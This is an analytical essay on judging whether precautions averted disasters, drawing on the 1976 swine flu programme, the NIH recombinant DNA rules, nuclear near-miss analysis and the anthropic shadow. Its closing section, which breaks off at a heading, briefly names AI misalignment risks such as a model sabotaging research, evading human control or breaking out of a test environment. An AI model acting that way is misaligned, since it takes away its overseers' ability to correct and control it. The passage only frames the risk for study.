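### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, a wave of respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the influenza viruses that laboratories found there were A/Victoria, the strain then circulating worldwide. But five soldiers, one of whom died, had a swine influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic.

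*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) describes how the army traced the outbreak. Laboratories had stored blood from hospitalized recruits for a study of another virus, and antibodies in these samples revealed eight more cases. The investigators tested other recruits and estimated that the virus had infected about 230 recruits. None of the patients they interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person.

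The swine virus then disappeared. The last known patient entered hospital on 9 February. None of 39 recruits who arrived later that month had developed antibodies to the virus after five weeks. Outside the base, health officials confirmed A/Victoria infections in 301 people by 19 March, but nobody isolated the swine virus there.

### The decision to vaccinate everyone

A month after the outbreak, there was no evidence either way about whether a pandemic would follow (Dowdle 2006, *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*). A quiet spring offered little reassurance, because in 1918 several months had passed between an early outbreak at an army base and the widespread epidemics of late summer. People under 50 had no antibodies to the new virus. For once there was time to make a vaccine before the next winter, but only if the government acted quickly.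 Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise more.

David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population. According to the memo to the health secretary, the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March 1976, and Congress provided $137 million. Sencer and the programme's former head describe these events in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006).

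Vaccination began in October, after manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine until the government took on their legal liability. In ten weeks 45 million people, about a fifth of the population, received it. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination against swine flu.

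Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues later counted 532 people who developed the syndrome after receiving the vaccine. Some would have fallen ill anyway, so the team compared vaccinated and unvaccinated adults and estimated slightly under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or somewhat over 400 in all.

### Why the vaccine cannot have stopped an epidemic

The virus had disappeared from Fort Dix almost eight months before public vaccination began. It did not reappear that summer, or in the southern hemisphere's winter. It also did not return after December, although much of the American flu season was still to come and about 170 million people were unvaccinated.

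Vaccination may also have protected people who were not vaccinated, but this could explain the absence of an epidemic only after October. Nor would it have stopped a typical pandemic strain. Each person infected with such a strain passes it to perhaps 1.5 to 2 others. With a fifth of the population immune, each would still infect 1.2 to 1.6, so the epidemic would grow. A less contagious virus might have died out. Justin Lessler and colleagues estimated in 2007 that each infected recruit at Fort Dix had infected about 1.2 others, which a fully effective vaccine in a fifth of the population would cut to just under one. But for vaccination to have stopped such a virus, the virus would have had to spread unnoticed from February to October and then die out just as people began looking hardest for it.

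That rules out the effort as an explanation but leaves the other three. The virus barely spread among recruits living in crowded barracks in midwinter, so it may have been unable to spread anywhere else, in which case there was no danger. Gaydos and colleagues also mention possible protections. Recruits had little contact with outsiders, about nine in ten people over 50 at one clinic on the base had antibodies, and competition from A/Victoria may have held the new virus back. They conclude that the reasons the new virus disappeared are unknown.

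A related virus did cause an epidemic in 1977, starting in China and the Soviet Union. It closely matched strains from around 1950, not the one from Fort Dix, and had changed so little that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory freezer. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall suggested in 2015 that it may have escaped through a vaccine trial. The Fort Dix outbreak had renewed interest in such vaccines, so if Rozo and Gronvall are right, efforts to prevent a swine flu epidemic helped cause the 1977 epidemic.

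### What had to be decided in March

The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked a political scientist and a physician to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to, but did not object to preparing for a pandemic. The government had to order the vaccine in March or lose its chance, but it could have waited until summer or autumn to decide whether to inject anyone.

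Because officials treated the two decisions as one, nobody had to say what evidence would justify calling off the vaccinations. Officials therefore held no formal review, even after months without a new case. Experts later told Neustadt and Fineberg that their estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2% to 20%, but officials had not asked them for numbers at the time. In the closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg take up a recommendation from Congress's auditors that programmes based on thin evidence should have fixed points for reconsideration.

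Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine committee, had suggested stockpiling the vaccine. Neustadt later gave the name "Alexander's question" to a test for any such decision, which is to ask what new information would change your mind.

The case against stockpiling was that influenza might spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. The programme vaccinated about 4.5 million people a week, and at that rate the whole country would have taken most of a year. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defended his advice to vaccinate at once. He had advised the CDC and President Ford, and had developed the virus strain that manufacturers used to make the vaccine.

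A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right at different times. Suppose that in March there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill 50,000 Americans, and that vaccinating everyone beforehand would prevent half of the deaths. The programme would then save 2,500 lives on average. If the chance had fallen to 0.2% by October, after eight quiet months, the programme would save only 50 lives on average.

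At the rate Schonberger's team found, vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if one patient in twenty died, about 100 deaths. On these figures, officials were right to order the vaccine in March but should not have started using it in October. The probabilities are invented, and nobody knew about the side effect in either month, but a formal review in September would at least have forced officials to make the comparison.

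### Good decisions and good results

An evaluation of what the vaccine achieved should use everything learned since, and on that evidence the vaccine barely reduced the risk. But whether Sencer decided well depends on what he knew or could have found out in March 1976, because the quality of a decision doesn't guarantee its outcome.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision worse when they read that the patient had died than when they read that he had survived, although they knew the same odds as the doctor. The students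 who were asked said the outcome should not affect their judgement, but it did. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023 with about 700 Americans and found the same bias.

Baron and Hershey also tested decisions about gambles. Students rated a choice more highly if the option the person had rejected turned out badly. This is a particular problem for prevention, because when no disaster comes, doing nothing looks like it would have worked. Within days of the suspension, an article in the *New York Times* called the programme a "fiasco", and Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977. Sencer might have become a hero for the same memo if swine flu had arrived that winter.

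Outcomes are useful evidence when an evaluator does not know what the decision-maker knew. A surgeon who loses many patients may well be careless. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for judging by outcomes by telling students everything the doctor knew. The records of the swine flu programme are similarly full, so its critics can criticise the lack of a review in September without relying on how the winter turned out.

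### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In a typical experiment, scientists cut open a small ring of bacterial DNA, insert a gene from another species, and return the ring to a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He put off the experiment after a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

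In a July 1974 letter, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied. About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reconstructs the debate partly from tape recordings. The biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done without any hazard. On the last morning, the meeting voted to resume most experiments under safeguards. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed detailed restrictions.

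The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these conclusions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required two kinds of containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary hospital laboratory (P1) to one where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets (P4). Biological containment relied on bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain unlikely to colonise the human gut. For riskier work, researchers had to use weakened versions of K-12, of which no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

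### Testing the hazard directly

At NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues tested one of the worst fears, that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could spread the virus. They chose polyoma because it infects mice very easily, so even a small hazard should show up. The experiment was delayed because the guidelines required a P4 laboratory, and then delayed further by a lawsuit to stop it. In *Mack v. Califano* (Smith 1978), the judge found that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the environmental risks, and the work went ahead.

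The team put polyoma DNA into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the mice became infected. Some mice did when the researchers injected them with a bacterial virus containing two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. But polyoma itself was far more infectious, so moving its DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous.

Critics thought the tests were too easy to pass. Grist reports the objections of the historian Susan Wright, who drew on the transcript of a planning meeting. One scientist there admitted that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake, and another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also complained that NIH had played down the tumours that appeared in some animals. Her criticism limits what the experiments can show about hardier bacteria. But most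 researchers were using the K-12 strain, so it was the right one to test when deciding whether their work needed such strict rules.

Some evidence about K-12 was available even earlier. Two British scientists had told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids, small rings of DNA, to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ, as Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

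### Relaxing the rules step by step

NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, which Johnson (1982) lists in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and a procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other bacteria and fewer reports to NIH |
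| July 1981 | K-12 and a few similar systems exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, with advance review only for certain experiments |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so by July 1981 most of the research was exempt from the guidelines. Two prominent biologists, one of them an organiser of the Asilomar conference, had proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but NIH kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded.

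NIH's loosening of its recombinant DNA rules was a better test of withdrawing protection than the end of the swine flu programme. NIH removed protection gradually, starting where it had most reason to expect no harm, and could have restored it if something went wrong. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The number of recombinant DNA experiments also kept growing as the rules loosened. By 1995 scientists had done millions of them, and Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, knew of no documented hazard to public health.

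### Was the caution needless?

Berg and Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, conceded that the scientists who saw no risk in 1975 had been right. On that view, the rules prevented no harm and delayed research. LeRoy Walters, a former member of the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution set research back by two or three years at most. This research later produced insulin, vaccines and other medicines, and even a short delay to a useful medicine harms the patients waiting for it.

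Walters nevertheless thought the caution prudent. In 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. Some sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. The rules improved these habits while researchers gathered evidence. Berg and Singer also credit the scientists' openness with persuading officials to accept guidelines that could change, instead of a law. Congress considered 16 bills in 1977 and passed none.

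It is less clear how much researchers learned from the caution. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during most of the controversy, wrote that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to measure the real risks, as with the polyoma experiment. The original guidelines also had no clear procedure for revision. By early 1979, even Maxine Singer was complaining that they were being loosened too slowly. A moratorium of a few months and some early safety tests were probably justified. The case for keeping strict rules on K-12 until 1981 is much weaker, since experts had largely agreed four years earlier that it was harmless.

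Fredrickson proposed judging the meeting without any mention of the harms that failed to appear or the benefits that research later brought. This guards against outcome bias in both directions, because the benefits make the delay look foolish, just as a disaster would have made it look wise.

Reassessments for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 paid less attention to the original hazard. Hurlbut argued in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's legacy was the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, more than any of its rules. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that things could be kept "under control" when very few people did such work. He now thinks that researchers should not be the only ones to decide, and that the stakes are much higher because the tools have become cheap and widespread. If he is right, the decades without a catastrophe after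 1975 are a poor guide to the risks of genetic engineering today.

### Where the withdrawal test fails

A withdrawal test measures only the protection that people remove. When NIH exempted K-12, scientists still followed ordinary laboratory hygiene, and the strain still survived poorly in the gut. The absence of harm afterward shows that special laboratories added little to these protections, but not that scientists could safely have dropped the hygiene too.

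People also tend to withdraw protection when they already believe the danger is small. A collection of past withdrawals will therefore contain too many harmless cases and make warnings in general look more exaggerated than they are.

Even a large test can miss a rare harm. Kilbourne mentions a clinical trial of swine flu vaccine with 3,000 people. At one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, a trial of that size had a 97% chance of finding no extra cases, and the problem appeared only after millions of injections. A long record of safe experiments has the same weakness. If the chance of disaster were three in a million per experiment, there would still be a 5% chance of a million experiments without one, and the next million would bring three disasters on average. The record for recombinant DNA is more reassuring because scientists also know why K-12 is harmless.

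Delayed harm is even harder to assess. Between 1955 and 1963, millions of people received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, the virus in Berg's planned experiment. Cancer can take decades to appear, so a few healthy years after the injections were little evidence that the vaccine was safe. Researchers had to follow recipients for decades, and their studies mostly found no increase in cancer.

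Deliberate misuse may leave no public record. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons because the United States and the Soviet Union had already joined a treaty forbidding such weapons. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking that treaty, and its weapons scientists were using genetic engineering. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have explained the threat at Asilomar but was absent.

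Finally, relaxing a rule to see what happens is unsafe when the harm could be irreversible. NIH could do this with K-12 because it could tighten the rules again. Scientists at the 2025 anniversary meeting discussed a different kind of danger, mirror life, which refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and once they had spread they might be impossible to remove, even if the rules were restored.

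## Nuclear accidents estimated from near misses

Disabling a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling to test whether it prevents accidents would be far too dangerous, and reactor accidents are so rare that many years without one are only weak evidence of safety. Engineers therefore study near misses, which are incidents that could have become accidents but didn't, and calculate how likely each one was to become an accident.

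### The rule of three

Suppose an accident has the same probability p in every trial, and n independent trials pass without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could reasonably be, a statistician looks for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials with no event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. The calculation for recombinant DNA was an example, since a million safe experiments could not rule out a risk of three in a million.

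For nuclear power, the natural trial is a reactor-year, or one reactor running for one year. The last accident that damaged the core of an American power reactor was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years, so the upper limit on the accident rate is 3/4,500, or one accident in 1,500 reactor-years. The United States has 95 operating reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. At the upper limit, they would have an accident every 16 years on average.

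A common safety benchmark is one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Demonstrating that from an accident-free record alone would take 30,000 reactor-years, which a country with 95 reactors would need more than three centuries to accumulate. A single plant's record is weaker evidence, since 40 years without an accident are consistent with a risk as high as 7.5% a year.

Even the limit of one in 1,500 is a little too low, because the count starts just after an accident. Including Three Mile Island and the roughly 400 reactor-years before it raises the limit to about one in 1,000. The rule also assumes that the risk stayed the same, although plants and their operators have changed a great deal since 1979.

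### From an incident to a probability

A core-damage accident usually requires a series of failures. A near miss is informative because some of those failures happened, and engineers often know how reliable the remaining safeguards are. In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse near misses, and after Three Mile Island the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

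Analysts start with the reports that plants must file about safety problems. In 2024 there were 165, and a first screening eliminated 141. Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that was not in any of these reports, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

For each candidate incident, an analyst starts with a computer model of the plant built from event trees. An event tree begins with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. The probabilities come from records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. The analyst then changes the model to match the incident. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while equipment that worked generally keeps its usual failure probability, because it might have failed on another day. The analyst multiplies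 the probabilities along each path to core damage, then adds the results to get the chance that the incident would have become an accident.

If something has disrupted the plant, such as a storm that cuts its power, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that disruption. If a fault caused no disruption but made core damage more likely, the analyst calculates how much it raised that probability while it lasted, counting at most one year. This calculation is the risk-reduction formula in reverse, since it measures the risk added by a missing protection. An incident generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

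### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel and to inspect the lid of its reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in this lid. Water containing boric acid had been leaking through a cracked nozzle, probably for six to eight years, and had eaten a cavity through the thick steel. Over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a stainless steel lining three eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's cooling water. The NRC noted that the lining was meant to resist corrosion, not to bear the load.

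If the lining had burst, the cooling water would have escaped. Emergency pumps would have replaced it from a tank until the tank was empty, then drawn the spilled water back from a sump at the bottom of the building. But later that year the plant's owner found that debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the screen over the sump, and that debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year.

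NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the danger during the year before the discovery. From the growth rates of cracks and cavities, and partly from expert judgement, the analysts put the chance of a large break in the lid at 3%, a medium break at 1.5% and a small one at 17%. They then followed each break through the event trees. The main paths to core damage, with rounded figures, were:

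| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large break, sump blocked, cooling not recovered | 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0048 |
| Medium break, operators too slow to cool the plant, high-pressure pumps wrecked | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.0009 |
| Medium break, sump blocked, cooling not recovered | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| All other paths | | about 0.0003 |
| Total | | about 0.0062 |

Subtracting the plant's ordinary risk of about 0.00006 leaves an increase of roughly 0.006, or one in 160. No American incident since has received such a high estimate.

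The same numbers help explain why a real danger did not end in core damage. In about 78 of 100 such years, the lid would have held by luck. In about 21, it would have broken, but other protection, the emergency systems, would have cooled the core. Fewer than one year in 100 would have ended in core damage. The inspection came after that year had passed, so it deserves credit only for the years that followed, when the cavity would otherwise have kept growing.

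### How far to trust the model

When the analysts reran the Davis-Besse calculation, different assumptions about the damaged lid gave results from 0.003 to 0.03, and different assumptions about the sump gave results from 0.002 to 0.01. The incident looks serious in every case, but a tenfold range is wide for a number that someone might use to assign credit.

Estimates of the chance that the sump will be blocked have also risen sharply. A major 1975 study put it at one in a million, with hardly any explanation. Later models used one in 20,000. For a large break at Davis-Besse, the 2005 analysis used one in five, which is thousands of times higher than in those models. Part of the increase came from the plant's own debris, but the NRC also concluded that the older figures might be too low for plants in general.

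Faults can also make each other more dangerous. With a normal sump and normal pumps, the damaged lid would have added only about 0.0006 to the risk. With a sound lid, the sump and the pumps would have added a few millionths each. Someone who assessed the three faults separately and added the results would have missed about nine tenths of the risk.

Engineers worry most about a common cause, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. Davis-Besse had two independent emergency cooling systems, but both drew on the same sump. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima, Japan, flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors, and three of their cores melted.

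A storm in August 2020 brought the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa closer to such a failure, although the plant shut down smoothly. Wind damaged all six of the plant's power lines, and two diesel generators took over. About ten hours later, storm debris clogged the strainer on one generator's cooling water and began to clog the other's. NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) describes how the operators bypassed the clogged strainer. Both generators kept running until outside power returned the next day.

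The analysts assumed that 12.6% of events that clog at least one strainer in such conditions clog both. If each strainer had a 1% chance of clogging, both would clog about one time in 450 under this assumption, compared with one time in 10,000 if they clogged independently.

### Crediting a safety improvement

After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to keep portable pumps and generators, known as FLEX equipment, for emergencies that overwhelm the permanent ones. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) estimated a 0.08% chance that the storm at the Duane Arnold plant would have led to core damage. Without the FLEX equipment, the chance would have been about ten times higher, or 0.8%. FLEX therefore reduced the risk that day by about 0.7 percentage points.

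The operators decided not to move the equipment into position and never used it. It still gets the credit, like a levee in a year without a flood, because it was available if the generators failed.

The estimate depends on how reliable the portable equipment would have been, and there was little evidence about that. Preliminary data suggested that it failed several times as often as permanent equipment, so the analysts tripled the usual failure rates. An earlier estimate, in slides for the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, was 0.1%, exactly the threshold for a significant precursor. The final estimate was just below the threshold. The NRC has used the number of significant precursors to measure its own performance, so it had an interest in the lower figure. But the final analysis lists its changes to the standard model, so outsiders can check them.

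An improvement can also show up as fewer precursors, though counts are easy to misread. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, but two of them made up about 65% of the total risk, which had no clear trend. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common among the precursors.

The count also depends on how hard people look for problems, so a plant that inspects less can have a better record simply because it has found less. The hole at Davis-Besse, for example, did not appear in anyone's figures before the 2002 inspection. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts usually screened out failures that left a backup working. They later learned that some of these were serious enough to qualify, so the early counts are probably too low, but the simpler calculations they used until 1992 may have overstated some of the incidents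 they did count.

### Did the estimates match the accidents?

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reported the programme's first results, for the years 1969 to 1979. According to an NRC summary, it estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. One such accident actually occurred, at Three Mile Island, in a little over 400 reactor-years, a rate of about 2.3 per 1,000. Three Mile Island was also one of three incidents that contributed heavily to the estimate, which makes the match less impressive.

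The NRC later wrote that the figure caused controversy because it was comparatively high. The 1975 study had estimated a risk dozens of times lower, at about one accident in 20,000 reactor-years.

A slightly better test uses the programme's current list of significant precursors, which leaves out Three Mile Island because that incident did damage the core. Adding up the probabilities on the list gives a rough number of accidents to expect:

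| | 1969–1979 | 1980–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant precursors | 41 | 16 |
| Sum of their probabilities | about 1.0 | about 0.06 |
| Core-damage accidents | 1 | 0 |

Two incidents account for 0.7 of the first sum. One was a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The other was an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978.

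Both columns fit the record, but so would many other numbers. If the true expected total for the later period had been 0.6 accidents instead of 0.06, the chance of no accident would still have been 55%. The record does rule out the possibility that the early rate continued. At 1.7 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the United States should have had seven or eight since 1979, and the chance of having none would have been about one in 2,000. Either the plants became much safer or the 1982 estimate was much too high. The NRC believes that safety improved significantly, but says that precursor data should be only one input to that judgement.

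Adding up precursors also tends to give too high a total. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* examines this bias by comparing the simple sum with other methods. An invented example shows one way it can happen. Suppose storms cut a plant's power once in 20 years, its backup generators are out of action one thousandth of the time, and an accident requires both. In 20,000 reactor-years there should be one accident. There will also be about 1,000 storms, each counted as a thousandth of an accident, and 20 reactor-years without working generators, each counted as a twentieth of an accident. The storms and the generator outages each add up to one accident, so the total is two because the same risk is counted under both.

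Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC, asked whether real accidents, including Fukushima, had made such models unnecessary. Worldwide, the three best-known accidents damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so if Fukushima's three meltdowns count once because a single tsunami caused them. The owner of a particular plant can't use either average to determine whether its sump will block.

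### When a near miss looks like a success

In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues about the operators' mistake, but the warning never reached other plants. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which the same company had designed. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

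Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they judge them as successes. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff each read that a space mission had succeeded, had failed, or had been saved only by luck, and then rated the project's manager. Ratings of the lucky manager were close to those of the successful one and clearly better than those of the one whose mission failed. Baron and Hershey found the same outcome bias in judgements of doctors, but in this experiment participants could read that luck had decided the result.

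The second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on or wait when bad weather threatened. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often such conditions caused failures. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group took the riskier option more often.

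Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people made the riskier choices because they had learned from new evidence. Several safe journeys through bad weather are some evidence that the danger is smaller than the data suggest. But they found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, which makes it hard to describe the choices as sensible learning.

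Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A precursor estimate could encourage the second view, because "no damage" is less reassuring when the same report gives a one in 160 chance of core damage.

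### Close calls with nuclear war

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, and his family later accepted an award for his decision.

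To treat this as a precursor, an analyst would need to know what would have happened if he had reported an attack. War would have required his commanders to believe the report and the Soviet leaders to order a launch before radar showed that nothing was coming. If another officer in his place had a 50% chance of reporting an attack, and each of the next two steps had a 10% chance, the chance of war was 0.5%. If the probabilities of the three steps were instead 90%, 50% and 30%, it was 13.5%.

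Nobody can say which set is closer to the truth. Engineers have tested relief valves many thousands of times, but there is no such record of leaders deciding whether to launch missiles during a false alarm. Those who think the danger was small can point out that the radar would have shown no missiles, while those who think it was large can cite the tension of that month, when Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner and some leaders feared a surprise attack. There is no agreed model of the steps from false alarm to war, or of what might follow when an AI model breaks out of a test environment.

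The clean record is not much help either. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between them are consistent with a risk as high as about 4% a year. Close calls can also be treated as trials. If there had been 20 equally dangerous ones, the rule of three would limit the chance of war in each to about 15%. But historians have not agreed on a list, some governments keep their records secret, and every newly opened archive may add an incident. A longer list could mean that war was closer than people thought, or that the checks against it had worked more often.

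### Disasters that would leave no observers

Some disasters would leave nobody alive to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes the past look safer than it was. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, half of which suffer a giant asteroid impact. Nine out of ten impacts wipe out all intelligent life or stop it from evolving. Observers then exist on 500 planets without an impact and on 50 with one. Only 9% of the planets with observers have an impact in their past, although the true rate is 50%. In general, if P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q the probability that it leaves no observers, then

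share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past = P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

As Q approaches 1, this share falls to zero, no matter how large P is. The deadlier a type of disaster is, the less its absence from history would reveal about its frequency.

*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) applies a similar idea to policy. It compares a civilisation that deflects asteroids with one that ignores them. The people of the second will think that doing nothing has worked for as long as they survive, and if an asteroid destroys them, nobody will be left to regret the decision. Ignoring such a danger can therefore look better to the people who face it than it is.

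The main objection to the shadow is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose an observer with a clean record begins at even odds between the dangerous world above and a safer one in which asteroids hit only 5% of planets. In the safer world, 955 planets have observers and 950 of those have a clean record. If she takes her existence for granted, she compares the shares of inhabited planets with a clean record, which are 500 out of 550 in the dangerous world and 950 out of 955 in the safer one. These shares are close, so her estimate that the world is dangerous falls only from 50% to 48%. If she counts her existence as evidence, she compares shares of all planets, 500 out of 1,000 and 950 out of 1,000, and her estimate falls to 34%. A clean record from an indestructible probe that would have recorded any impact would also give 34%, so on this reasoning the shadow disappears. The philosopher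 Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the shadow does not create the kind of bias originally attributed to it.

The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports counting survival as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. However, if existing is evidence for worlds in which observers are more likely to exist, it also seems to favour theories that fill the universe with enormous numbers of observers, even before considering any astronomical evidence. Philosophers have not settled how to accept the prisoner's reasoning without this awkward consequence.

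People who accept survival as evidence can apply the rule of three to the human species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which puts the natural risk of extinction below about one in 67,000 a year. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall made a similar calculation in 2019 and concluded that the annual risk was very probably below one in 14,000 and likely below one in 87,000. They also argued that plausible observer effects would not change the result much. The limit covers only dangers present throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and not recent inventions such as nuclear weapons.

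The anthropic shadow is probably slight for nuclear war, since most such wars would leave survivors. If the probability of a war is 50% and the chance that a war leaves no observers is 10%, 47% of surviving worlds have a war in their past, which is close to the true rate. Near misses are also less affected, because people survive them by definition.

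## Whether safety work or limited ability has kept AI models from causing catastrophe

By December 2026, no AI model had caused a catastrophe. Developers put a lot of work into preventing one by training models to behave well, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what the models do. That work may be why none has happened, or today's models may not be capable enough to do catastrophic harm, however badly they behave.

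People worry about misuse, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They also worry about misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or evading human control.

All four explanations could apply. There may be no danger, because the models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe or would never try. The world may have been lucky, if a model could have caused one but the circumstances for it never arose. Other protection may have prevented one, such as the security of outside computer systems or the practical skill that laboratory work requires. The developers' safety effort may also have prevented one. Limited ability counts as "no danger" only for current models. The bacterium K-12 is as harmless today as it was in 1975, but developers release more capable models every few months.

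### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

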